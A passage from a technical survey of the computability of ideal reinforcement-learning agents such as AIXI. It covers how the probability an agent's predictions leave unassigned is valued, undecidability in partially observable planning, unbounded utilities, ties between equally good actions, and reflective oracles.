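The recursive value is the sum over all steps t, and over all histories h of length t, of

P(h) × γ_t r_t.

(Leike and Hutter also divide both by the total weight of all steps, which doesn't affect comparisons.)

The recursive value includes every reward the agent receives, while the iterative value includes only rewards in histories that go on forever. The two are equal if the environment never ends. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative value of α is 0, so an agent that maximizes iterative value chooses β and gives up almost all the available reward. Leike and Hutter explain that Hutter originally used the iterative value to define infinite-horizon AIXI because it adapts a standard method of game search.

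The recursive value is also easier to compute. Suppose an environment gives a single reward at step 1, and sends the percept for each later step t only after a certain program halts on input t. The recursive value is the weight of that first reward, whatever the program does. The iterative value equals that weight if the program halts on every input, and is 0 otherwise. Computing the iterative value therefore requires deciding whether the program halts on every input, which is a Pi-2 question that a program with a halting oracle cannot always answer.

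As the cut-off m increases, the sum in the iterative definition may rise because more rewards arrive or fall because more histories have ended, so approximating each sum from below gives no reliable lower bound on their limit. In the recursive definition, later steps only add terms, so if no reward is negative, every partial sum is a lower bound on the limit. Once divided by the probability of the observed history, the recursive value of the best policy is limit computable, whereas Leike and Hutter can place the iterative value only at level Pi-2. With a fixed lifetime instead of an infinite horizon, both are limit computable.

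### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on histories. An agent with such a utility function has to interpret the semimeasure loss before it can calculate expected utility.

The loss can be read as the probability of death. A history then ends when the agent dies, so the utility function must assign a number to both finite and infinite histories, and the expected utility is an ordinary average over all of them. The recursive value is the special case in which a finite history is worth the rewards received before it ends.

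The other reading treats the loss as ignorance. The history continues, but the agent's hypothesis gives no prediction about how. The agent then considers every probability distribution that shares out the missing probability among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter average over this set with the Choquet integral, an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced for quantities that do not add up like ordinary probabilities. For a utility u that is never negative, it is the area under the curve

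ν(u ≥ b), for b from 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the utility is at least b. Probability lost after some finite history counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if every continuation of that history has a utility of at least b. The integral therefore values each unfinished history at its worst continuation. For a bounded utility, it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set allows.

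The choice between the readings can reverse a preference, as the toy environment from the start of the report shows. Wyeth and Hutter call it "perilous" because action 2 gives a reward of 2 instead of 1 but half the time ends the interaction before giving any reward. The earlier values, 1 for always choosing action 1 and 2/3 for always choosing action 2, are recursive values.

Wyeth and Hutter mention that the Choquet value of the risky policy is higher than 2/3. We can calculate it from the number n of rewards that the agent receives before the interaction stops:

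1. The probability of receiving exactly n rewards is 2^-(n+1), because the agent survives n times and then doesn't.
2. The reward at step t has weight 2^-t, so the n rewards of 2 are worth 2 × (1 − 2^-n).
3. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation gives 1 at every later step, which is worth 2^-n in total.
4. The unfinished history therefore counts as 2 − 2 × 2^-n + 2^-n = 2 − 2^-n.

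The Choquet value is the sum of 2^-(n+1) × (2 − 2^-n) over all integers n ≥ 0. The first term in the bracket contributes 2 and the second subtracts 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3, which leaves 4/3. The cautious policy loses no probability, so it is still worth 1.

| Way of valuing | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | 1 | 0 | Always action 1 |
| Recursive value | 1 | 2/3 | Always action 1 |
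| Choquet integral | 1 | 4/3 | Always action 2 |

The Choquet agent is pessimistic, but it still prefers the risky policy because its worst case is a reward of 1 at every step, which is no worse than what the cautious policy gets. If the lowest possible reward were some r between 0 and 1, the risky policy would be worth 2/3 + 2r/3. The two policies would tie at r = 1/2, and at r = 0 the risky policy would be worth 2/3 again. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the recursive value whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. So adding 0 to the list of possible rewards reverses the ranking, even if this environment never gives that reward.

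The worst case also leaves out some of what the agent knows. Action 2 has always given a reward of 2, and the agent plans to keep choosing it, but the worst case may still assign the lost probability to continuations with rewards of 1. If the agent trusted the reward rule and its own plan, the risky policy would be worth 2.

The recursive value has its own odd dependence, on the zero point of the reward scale. If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. The cautious policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, because ending early avoids further negative rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied such suicidal agents in 2016. The Choquet values both fall by 3, to −2 and −5/3, so their order does not change.

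Neither interpretation is clearly better. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a principled way to distribute the missing probability. An agent designer who uses the universal prior has to choose explicitly how to treat that probability, because the utility function on infinite histories doesn't determine it.

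### Approaching the best value from below

Wyeth and Hutter again use compactness to prove that an optimal policy exists under either reading if the utility function is continuous. If the agent may die, continuity must also cover finite histories, so a long finite history must have nearly the same utility as any infinite history that continues it.

Their Theorem 16 assumes a utility that is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative. A policy's value, calculated with the Choquet integral, is then lower semicomputable if the policy and environment together give a lower semicomputable semimeasure. The value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable if the environment is.

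If the worst continuation of a finite history is worth more than some fraction q, a program can confirm this by extending the history in every possible way, one step at a time, and approximating the utility of each extension from below. König's lemma guarantees that at some finite length the estimate for every extension has passed q, and the program can stop. The program can therefore approximate the worst cases from below and combine them with lower estimates of the probabilities to get a lower estimate of the policy's value. To estimate the value of the best policy, it works on more and more policies in parallel and keeps the highest estimate so far.

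An agent can use such a value to compare a policy with a fixed alternative. If a safe option is worth exactly 1, the agent can confirm that a policy is better than it whenever that is true, but may never confirm that a policy is not better. When the agent compares two policies with values of this kind, it can only make guesses that it may later revise.

The theorem does not extend to every utility under the death reading. If some rewards are negative, finding that a history is more likely to continue may lower its expected value, so a program's earlier estimate may have been too high. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that the theorem doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's results on near-optimal policies, which only require values to be limit computable.

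### Exact comparison in finite models

An algorithm can again compare policies exactly in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning under uncertainty, if the discount factor, probabilities and rewards are all rational numbers. An MDP has finitely many states and actions. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent always sees which state it is in.

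If a policy's choice depends only on the current state, its values satisfy one linear equation for each state. In the perilous environment, let V be the recursive value of always choosing action 2. With probability 1/2 the agent receives 2 and faces the same situation again, and everything has weight 1/2, so

V = 1/2 × 1/2 × (2 + V),

which gives V = 2/3. With more states there are more equations, but they still have fractions as their solutions, and a program can compare these exactly. A discounted MDP always has an optimal policy of this simple kind, and there are only finitely many such policies, so a program can also find the exact value of the best one. Linear programming does this without checking every policy.

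The same method works for a finite-state utility if we treat each combination of an environment state and a utility-machine state as a single state. Even some utilities that a program cannot evaluate by reading histories are easy to handle here. For example, the probability that the agent ever presses a button is the probability of reaching certain states. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that an algorithm can compute the highest such probability in polynomial time.

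An algorithm can still make the comparison when an adversary chooses the transition probabilities at every step, within fixed limits. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* that deciding whether an agent can guarantee more than a given expected discounted or long-run average reward in this setting is as hard as solving simple stochastic games. Algorithms can solve these games, but nobody knows whether one can do so in polynomial time.

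### Planning when the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent's observations may not reveal the state, so it has to track a probability for each state. It may reach infinitely many combinations of these probabilities.

Comparing two given policies can still be easy. If each policy uses finite memory, it forms a finite Markov chain together with the environment, and linear equations give its exact discounted value as before. It is harder to determine what the agent could achieve when it may choose any policy.

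Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, prove that no algorithm can always decide whether there is a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. This holds for discounted reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward, and avoiding certain states. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, had obtained the result from probabilistic finite automata, machines that move between states at random as they read a string. No algorithm can always decide whether there is a string that such a machine accepts with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that receives no useful observations must fix its sequence of actions in advance, which is equivalent to choosing a string for the machine to read.

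With discounting, the agent can still approximate the best value. Later rewards contribute little, so it can cut the problem off at a suitable step and work backwards from there. Latha and colleagues note that this makes the strict threshold question semi-decidable. A program that tests in both directions runs forever only when the best value exactly equals the threshold. Exact comparison can therefore fail because of ties, even when the agent's data are all fractions.

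Without discounting, allowing a margin often doesn't help. Fijalkow and colleagues credit Condon and Lipton (1989) with the result that no program can always tell whether the highest probability of reaching a goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed. A program can confirm a probability above 2/3 by finding a policy that reaches the goal often enough within some number of steps. To confirm a probability below 1/3, it would have to rule out every longer plan, because there is no point after which the remaining steps are negligible.

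| What the agent wants under partial observation | Can a program decide whether some policy beats a threshold? | Can it approximate the best value? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted reward | No | Yes |
| Total undiscounted reward | No | No |
| Long-run average reward | No | No |
| Reaching a goal | No | No |
| Avoiding a bad state forever | No | Yes |

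The last row, avoiding a bad state, is an exception that is easy to miss in the older papers. The 1999 abstract extends its undecidability results to "corresponding approximation problems" in general, and the 2003 abstract limits this to undiscounted objectives. Avoiding a bad state is an undiscounted objective, but Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2025 result that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding it in every POMDP.

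Restricting the environment can make approximation possible for the other objectives. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that receive no observations and want a high long-run average. If the influence of the starting state fades whatever the agent does, only its recent actions matter much, and a program can approximate the best average. No program, however, can decide in every case whether that average exceeds a given threshold. The distant past becomes negligible here, as the distant future does under discounting.

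Fijalkow and colleagues allow observations but require that the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that learns the state never loses track of it afterward. Under this condition, their algorithm approximates to any precision the probability of reaching a goal. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) gives an exponential-time method for another class of POMDPs, in which the agent is sure to learn the full state eventually.

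These limits also apply to agents that care about risk as well as the average outcome. Conditional value at risk measures risk by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Latha and colleagues show that the threshold question for this measure is also undecidable with discounting and partial observation. The same question is open for a measure that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

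### Learning the probabilities from samples

So far the agent has known its environment's probabilities, or at least had a program for them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, ask when an agent needs neither. In their setting, the agent knows the finitely many states and actions of an MDP and always sees the current state, but does not know the transition probabilities. It can try actions and return to the starting state at any time.

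A utility function is learnable in their sense if some algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of steps. The limit may depend only on the margin, the allowed probability of failure, and the numbers of states and actions. It may not depend on the unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that every computable utility is learnable:

1. From the margin, compute a horizon H after which the rest of the history hardly matters.
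2. Replace the utility by an approximation that depends only on the first H steps.
3. Treat every history of up to H steps as a separate state, and give the approximate utility as a reward at the end.
4. Apply a known learning algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps.

If the approximation always differs from the real utility by at most a quarter of the margin, then any policy whose approximate utility is within half the margin of the highest approximate utility also has a real utility within the full margin of the highest real utility.

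The utility "1 if the agent ever reaches the goal, 0 otherwise" shows what can go wrong without computability. Suppose the agent must enter one of two rooms and stay there. In one room it reaches the goal with probability p at each step, and in the other it never does. The right room is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent may take a million samples and p is one in a billion, it will almost certainly see no difference between the rooms and have to guess. Any larger fixed number of samples has the same problem, because p can be made smaller still without adding states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a wrong guess would be harmless, since the right room would be worth only about one ten-millionth.

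The theorem guarantees only that a limit exists, and the limit may be enormous. Four states and two actions give 8^7, or about two million, histories of seven steps. Computability is also not necessary for learning, since Yang and colleagues construct a learnable utility that fails their condition. They conjecture, however, that most, if not all, of the learnable utilities in the literature satisfy it. The ones they check include reward machines, which are finite-state utilities of the kind Kosoy suggested.

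### Unbounded utilities

The method for computable beliefs relied on a finite alphabet, which makes every computable utility bounded. If a percept can be any whole number, expected utility may be uncomputable even though the utility and the probabilities are computable. Let the utility be the first percept. If a program M halts at step t, the first percept is 2^t with probability 2^-t and 0 otherwise. If M never halts, the first percept is always 0. A program can approximate the probabilities by running M for long enough, because a late halt changes them very little. But the expected utility is 1 if M halts and 0 if it does not, so a program that could approximate the expected utility to within 1/3 for every M would solve the halting problem.

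With beliefs as broad as the universal prior, the expected utility may not be a finite number. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable environment, with probabilities that shrink no faster than some computable function of an environment's place in a list of programs. The utility depends only on the percepts and is "computably unbounded" from above, which means that a program can read finite sequences of percepts and report lower bounds on the utility, and that for any whole number, some sequence has a bound above it.

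For any number m, a program can then search for a finite sequence of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least m. De Blanc uses this to construct environments that ignore the agent's actions and produce such a sequence, with m set to the output of some other program. The largest output of programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length. Utilities in these environments can therefore grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility. They contribute this under every policy because they ignore the agent's actions.

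De Blanc's abstract concludes that the expected utility of any policy is undefined if the utility is unbounded. The theorems are more precise:

| Utility is computably unbounded | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|
| From above | Undefined or +∞ |
| From below | Undefined or −∞ |
| From above and below | Undefined |

If a utility is unbounded above but never negative, its expected value is therefore +∞ under every policy. Each policy then has a defined value, but the agent still has no way to choose between them because the values are all equal.

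The result also covers some uncomputable utilities on finite alphabets. One example is the number of the step at which the first 1 appears, or 0 if none ever does. A program can't compute this utility for the history 000..., but it can output the value once it finds a 1, and that value can be arbitrarily large. As long as the agent has seen only 0s, the utilities of the remaining possible histories are still unbounded, and the expected utility is still infinite.

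Some unbounded utilities still have a finite expected value. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, the length of the shortest program that produces them. No program can confirm arbitrarily high complexity, so the search for ever more valuable sequences fails. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that considers fewer environments or cares about something other than its percepts, and convergence then depends on the particular utility. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility may be the simplest remedy, since its expected value always exists.

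## Choosing an action when values may tie

To choose an action, an agent compares what each action would be worth if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. If its beliefs and utility are computable, it can calculate the value of its best action to any precision, but it may be unable to find an action that has this value.

### Two actions that may tie

Suppose an agent must choose between the two gambles from the previous section. Action 1 wins a prize worth 1 with probability 1/2, and action 2 wins it with probability 1/2 + x, where x is positive if a program M halts and 0 otherwise.

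Since x is never negative, action 2 is at least as good as action 1 whatever M does. The agent can therefore take action 2, even though it cannot always find out whether action 2 is strictly better. The choice becomes uncomputable only if we add a rule for ties. If the agent must take action 1 whenever the two are equal, it takes action 1 exactly when M never halts.

Without such a rule, the choice is uncomputable only if either action might be the better one. Suppose M prints 0 or 1 if it halts. Let x be 2^-t if M halts at step t and prints 0, −2^-t if it halts at step t and prints 1, and 0 if it never halts. A program can still approximate x by running M for long enough. Now suppose a program, the chooser, always halts and returns a best action for every M. We can write a program D that does the following:

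1. It runs the chooser on D's own code. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own code.)
2. It prints 1 if the chooser returns action 2, and 0 if the chooser returns action 1.

If the chooser returns action 2 for D, then x is negative and action 1 is better. If it returns action 1, then x is positive and action 2 is better. The chooser is wrong either way, so no program can always choose a best action.

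However, D cannot halt until it has finished running the chooser, so if the chooser takes 20 steps, the wrong action lowers the value by less than 2^-20, or about one millionth.

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, finds the same obstacle in a version of AIXI that considers only environment programs that always halt. A program can calculate the value of every action to any precision, but picking the action with the highest value may take forever.

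### What exact optimality costs

Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how hard it is to choose an exactly optimal action. They prove in Theorem 8 that if the best attainable value is at level Delta-n, some optimal policy is at level Delta-(n+1). Their proof breaks ties by listing the actions in a fixed order. The agent takes the action whose value is strictly higher than that of every action before it in the list and at least as high as that of every action after it. If the values are computable, a program can confirm the first condition when it holds and refute the second when it fails. With a halting oracle, a program can decide both conditions, so the policy is at Delta-2.

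By Theorem 11, if the best attainable value is at level Delta-n, then for any chosen margin, some policy whose value is within that margin of the best is also at Delta-n. At each step, the agent compares the actions by approximate value, as in the earlier procedure for a finite list of options.

The table gives the resulting levels for discounted rewards. The recursive value counts every reward the agent receives, while the iterative value counts only rewards in histories that never end. A policy is "hard" for a level if anyone who could consult it could answer every question at that level.

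| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment (either value) | Delta-2 | Delta-1 |
| AIXI, recursive value | Delta-3, Sigma-1-hard | Delta-2, Sigma-1-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value | Delta-4, Pi-2-hard | Delta-3, Pi-2-hard |

The two values agree in the first row because the known environment never ends. The hardness results hold for a specially chosen universal machine, whose programs determine how much weight AIXI gives each environment. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) restate their results in terms of the recursive value, which they call "arguably the correct one".

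*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) summarizes these results as showing that AIXI is not limit computable but near-optimal AIXI is. The table supports the first claim only for the iterative value. For the recursive value, the upper bound of Delta-3 is above limit computability and the lower bound of Sigma-1 is below it, so these bounds do not determine whether AIXI is limit computable.

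Some of the hardness comes from the rule for breaking ties. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which exact optimality is Pi-2-hard. After a signal that encodes a number n, action β earns a reward of 1 forever, while action α is equally good only if infinitely many searches, one for each whole number, all succeed. The agent favours α in a tie, so its choice reveals whether they all succeed. If it favoured β, it would still be optimal and could take β every time without calculating anything. Their proof therefore shows only that one particular optimal policy is hard to compute.

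### One opponent with no computable best response

The argument with the chooser used a separate decision for every program M. A single computable environment can present all these decisions in turn, with program n determining x at step n. No computable policy is exactly optimal in this environment, because for any such policy, some program n can run the policy through step n and make the action it takes there the worse one.

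Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a result of this kind for games. Economists had mostly modelled players of limited ability as finite automata. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but Zame and Nachbar point out that there may be no automaton that can find it, although a Turing machine can. They asked whether Turing machines could also find best responses to one another, and showed that this is not always possible. In many discounted repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Turing machine can play a strategy to which no Turing machine can play a best response.

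The safe strings from the Kleene tree make such an opponent easy to imagine. The opponent reads the agent's moves as binary digits. It cooperates as long as they form a safe string, then defects forever. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each step on which the opponent cooperates and 0 otherwise, and its own two moves are otherwise equally good. The opponent only needs a finite calculation to check whether a string is safe. The best responses are the sequences that stay safe forever, but every sequence that a program generates eventually stops being safe. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more at once, so the opponent's strategy must be more complicated.)

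The agent can still get as close to the best value as it likes. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can search for a string that is safe for the first 66 moves, because all later moves together are worth at most 0.01. By the first row of the table, the agent can also get arbitrarily close to the best value against any computable opponent in a discounted game with bounded payoffs.

### Why no computable agent is AIXI

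AIXI is uncomputable even without a rule for breaking ties. Leike and Hutter prove in Theorem 14 that no computable policy is optimal under the universal prior, whichever universal machine defines the prior. To prove this, they assume that some program computes an optimal policy and construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows this policy and a reward of 1 forever once it does anything else.

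1. The environment is computable because the policy is, so the universal prior gives it some positive weight w.
2. If the agent follows the policy in this environment, it always gets 0. The universal prior learns to predict the rewards of the policy that the agent actually follows, so the value it gives to continuing falls towards 0.
3. The environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below w. It would reward any deviation with 1 forever, so deviating is worth at least w.
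4. Once continuing is worth less than w, the policy is no longer optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument also shows that no single program can approximate AIXI's behaviour to every margin, whichever universal machine is used. Suppose a program could take any margin 2^-k and return a policy within that margin of optimal. A fixed program together with the number k describes the environment that punishes this policy. Specifying k takes about 2 log₂ k extra bits, so the environment's weight is at least some constant divided by k². For large k this is far more than 2^-k, so the policy falls short of optimal by more than the margin, which contradicts the assumption.

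For a suitable universal machine, even one fixed margin is too much to ask. In Theorem 17, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives weight 1/2 to a special environment and weight 1/8 to an ordinary universal mixture. The special environment behaves like the mixture until it sends a signal that encodes a number n. The agent then has two options:

| | Program n halts | Program n never halts |
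|---|---|---|
| Action α | 1/2 forever | 1/2 forever |
| Action β | 1 forever | The environment ends |

If we scale values so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, the right action is worth at least 1/2 more than the wrong one in the special environment. This environment has a weight of 1/2, so it adds at least 1/4 to the right action's lead. The ordinary mixture has a weight of 1/8 and can favour the wrong action by at most 1, so it reduces the lead by at most 1/8. The right action is therefore always ahead by at least 1/8. Any policy within 1/9 of optimal has to take β exactly when program n halts, so no computable policy is that close to optimal.

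### Small losses and fixed losses

In this last example, the values of α and β are far apart, but no program can approximate them well enough to determine which is higher. A program that erred on only finitely many signals could be corrected by storing the right answers for them, so every program must err on infinitely many. Each time, the agent loses at least 1/8 by its own estimate.

If an agent can compute the values of its actions but can't always tell whether two values are equal, it can still make its loss as small as it likes. But when its beliefs make the values themselves uncomputable, it may be unable to reduce its loss below a fixed amount, however long it calculates.

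Whether the title of the forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* is true depends on what rationality requires and what the agent believes. If a rational agent must always take an exactly optimal action, the title is true even for some computable beliefs, by the chooser argument. But a computable agent with computable beliefs and a computable utility can be within a millionth of optimal, so the conflict hardly matters in practice for such an agent. It does matter under the universal prior in Theorem 17, because no computable agent with that prior can be within 1/9 of optimal. In a finite, fully observed decision problem whose probabilities, rewards and discount factor are all fractions, an agent can be computable and exactly optimal.

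Another post, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, deals with ties in updateless decision theory (UDT). In this model, the agent searches for proofs about what would follow if its program returned a particular action. Such an agent cannot always identify the action with the highest real-valued utility. The post therefore proposes that the agent spend a fixed time searching for proofs that an action yields a utility of at least u, where u is a rational number, and then take the action with the highest proven bound. This always produces an action, but the agent may stop searching before it finds good enough bounds.

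A commenter suggested that the agent find both upper and lower bounds and act once one action's range lies wholly above the others. This would avoid stopping too early, but the agent would wait forever if the best actions tied. The post's author saw a different problem. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it can prove any claim of the form "if I take this action, then...", including a worthless upper bound. Another commenter mentioned the usual safeguard, a "chicken rule" that makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take.

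A halting oracle can decide whether two real utilities are equal if a program can approximate both. The post's claim that even an oracle could not do this is therefore too strong for such utilities.

### How small losses add up

An agent that accepts a small loss at every step may lose much more in total. Suppose each step offers a reward of 0.5 or 0.49, and the choice affects nothing later. An agent with a margin of 0.01 might take 0.49 every time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a first weight of 1, it loses

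0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...) = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1

out of a possible 50. In general, the total loss can be as much as the margin divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. To keep the total within 0.01 here, the agent needs a margin of 0.0001 at each step.

Leike and Hutter's proof of Theorem 11 uses the same margin at every step, which bounds the loss from each choice but not from the whole policy. The theorem still holds, because the agent can instead use a margin of ε/2^(k+1) at step k, and these margins add up to ε/2. Leike and Hutter also point out that the margin can shrink over time at any computable rate, so that the value of the agent's policy approaches the best attainable value.

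In their 2017 paper, Leike and Hutter use shrinking margins to construct a limit-computable agent that learns to do well in every computable environment. AIXI may explore too little to do this. Their agent is based on Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount and otherwise acts like AIXI. They replace its exactly optimal choices with near-optimal ones. Under suitable discounting, the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value, averaged over time, still shrinks to 0, so exactly optimal choices would not improve this long-run average.

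### Randomizing near a tie

Near a tie, a deterministic program's choice may depend on which programs supply the values, as the section on comparing histories showed. An agent can avoid this by choosing at random, with probabilities that change gradually with the values. For two actions worth v₁ and v₂, it could take action 2 with probability

1/2 + (v₂ − v₁)/(2ε),

replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. At a tie, each action has probability 1/2. If one action is better by at least ε, the agent always takes it. The expected loss is greatest when the values differ by ε/2. The agent then takes the worse action with probability 1/4 and loses ε/8 on average.

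The probability is computable because small errors in the values change it only slightly. The agent chooses an action by generating random binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and taking action 2 if the number is below this probability. It can stop once it has enough digits to tell, which eventually happens with probability 1. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use a similar procedure in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to sample from any probabilities that a program can approximate.

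Katayama instead adds randomness to the agent's beliefs, multiplying the prior weight of each environment program by 1 − δd, where d is a random number between 0 and 1 chosen separately for each program. Katayama suggests setting δ to 2^-64, which is too small to matter for ordinary purposes. The programs must always halt and be able to use conditional statements, so that for any two actions, some environment rewards them differently. Exact ties then have probability 0, so the agent can find its best action with probability 1.

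This agent is exactly optimal for slightly altered beliefs. There is also no fixed limit on how long a comparison takes. For example, suppose we add a random number between 0 and 2^-64 to one of two values. The chance that the new values differ by less than 2^-84 is at most 2^-19, or about one in 500,000, so very long comparisons are possible but rare.

### Reflective oracles

Ties are unavoidable in some games. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If either player favours one side, the other can exploit it, so in equilibrium both choose heads with probability 1/2. Heads and tails then have exactly the same value for each player. But the players cannot break this tie arbitrarily, because a player who always chose heads would lose to an opponent who predicted it.

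Two players who try to predict each other by running each other's programs will never finish, because each run starts another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this regress. One can ask such an oracle whether a program's probability of printing a given symbol is greater than some fraction p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p, but it may answer at random if they are equal.

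Wyeth and colleagues explain why the oracle is sometimes allowed to answer at random, using a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print α with probability above 1/2, then prints β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would never print α. If it always answered no, it would also be wrong, because the program would always print α. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time. The program then prints α with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

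An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between actions α and β, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

1. It writes a program that prints α with probability 1/2 + (V(α) − V(β))/2, where V(α) and V(β) are the values of the two actions.
2. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2.
3. It takes α if the answer is yes and β if the answer is no.

If the actions' values differ, the oracle must identify the better action. If they are equal, either answer gives a best action. The agent therefore always makes an exactly optimal choice without having to find out whether there is a tie.

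A reflective oracle is not computable, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that some reflective oracles are limit computable when programs print only two symbols. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to larger alphabets. Agents that use such an oracle can treat one another as part of the environment. Their beliefs give positive probability to every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can play, including their own optimal strategies. Game theorists call the problem of finding such beliefs the grain of truth problem.

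Wyeth and colleagues also construct limit-computable strategies that work in any computable game, even if the players don't know its rules at the start. Each player uses Thompson sampling, picking a possible environment at random according to its beliefs and acting optimally in it. The probability that a player's strategy is within any given margin of a best response approaches 1 over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies reflective oracles to agents that must also predict their own future actions.

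Reflective oracles also change how an agent treats environments that may end. If a program might never print its next symbol, the oracle has to divide the missing probability among the possible symbols, and different oracles may do this differently. In the environment from Theorem 17, the interaction ends after β if program n never halts. An agent with a reflective oracle instead expects percepts that the oracle fills in, and these partly determine the value of β. The agent's choice is optimal for these completed beliefs but may not be for the original ones.

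### Choosing from a continuous range

If an agent has finitely many actions and makes only one decision, some program always prints a best action, even if nobody can tell which program it is. With a continuous range of actions, there may be no such program.

*Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (Boche, Pohl and Poor, 2025) reviews what a program can compute here. Suppose each action is a point in a box with computable sides, and its utility is a computable continuous function of the point. A program can always compute the best utility, and if only one point reaches it, a program can compute that point too. It divides the box into smaller and smaller pieces and discards each piece once it can confirm that every utility there is below the best. The remaining pieces shrink towards the best point.

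If several points are best, it may be that none of them is computable. Specker gave an example of such a function in 1959. We can construct another from the Kleene-tree utility with its sign reversed, for which every computable history is worth less than 0 and only uncomputable histories reach 0:

1. Represent each binary history as a number between 0 and 1, by changing its 1s to 2s and reading the result in base 3. Give this number the utility of the history.
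2. These numbers leave gaps between them. Fill each gap with a straight line between the utilities at its two ends.

The endpoints of every gap come from computable histories, so their utilities are negative, as are all the utilities on the line between them. The highest utility is therefore 0, but no computable number reaches it. An agent can compute it and find actions with utilities arbitrarily close to 0, but can never name a best action.

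In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) ask whether one program can find the best action for every value of a parameter. Suppose the agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1, and the utility is a × y, where y is a real number that it can approximate. The highest utility is |y|, which is computable. The best action is 1 when y is positive and −1 when y is negative, so it jumps by 2 as y passes 0. A program can read only finitely many approximations to y before choosing. If y is 0, these approximations may also fit a small positive number and a small negative number. The program's choice will then be at least 1 away from the best action for one of those two numbers.

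Lee and colleagues prove in general that if the best action jumps by a distance κ in this way, no computable function can approximate it to within any distance smaller than κ/2. They find such jumps in neural network training, portfolio selection and linear programming, sometimes even when the best value is computable.

However, an agent can choose an action far from the best one and still lose little value. In the example, it can choose a = y/ε when y is between −ε and ε, and otherwise choose 1 or −1 to match the sign of y. This choice is computable, and the loss is at most ε/4, which occurs when y is ε/2 or −ε/2. As y increases, the action moves gradually from −1 to 1, much as an agent with two separate actions can gradually change the probability of each.

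Practical algorithms often optimize one coordinate at a time. Boche and colleagues give a function for which this method always approaches an uncomputable minimizer, even though the function also has computable ones. No program can then guarantee how close the current point is to that minimizer. But the minimum value is computable, so a program can stop once the function's value at the current point is close enough to it.

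## Computing a utility function from an agent's preferences

Economists and psychologists who study an agent usually start with its choices between gambles and look for a utility function that accounts for them. Suppose a program can confirm each of the agent's strict preferences between gambles, and the preferences meet some standard conditions. Then another program can compute a utility function from them, and neither program has to recognise when the agent is indifferent between two gambles.

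### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which an agent ranks gambles by expected utility:

1. The agent can rank any two gambles, possibly as a tie, and the ranking is transitive.
2. If the agent prefers Q to P, it also prefers a gamble that gives Q with some positive probability, and R otherwise, to the same gamble with P in place of Q.
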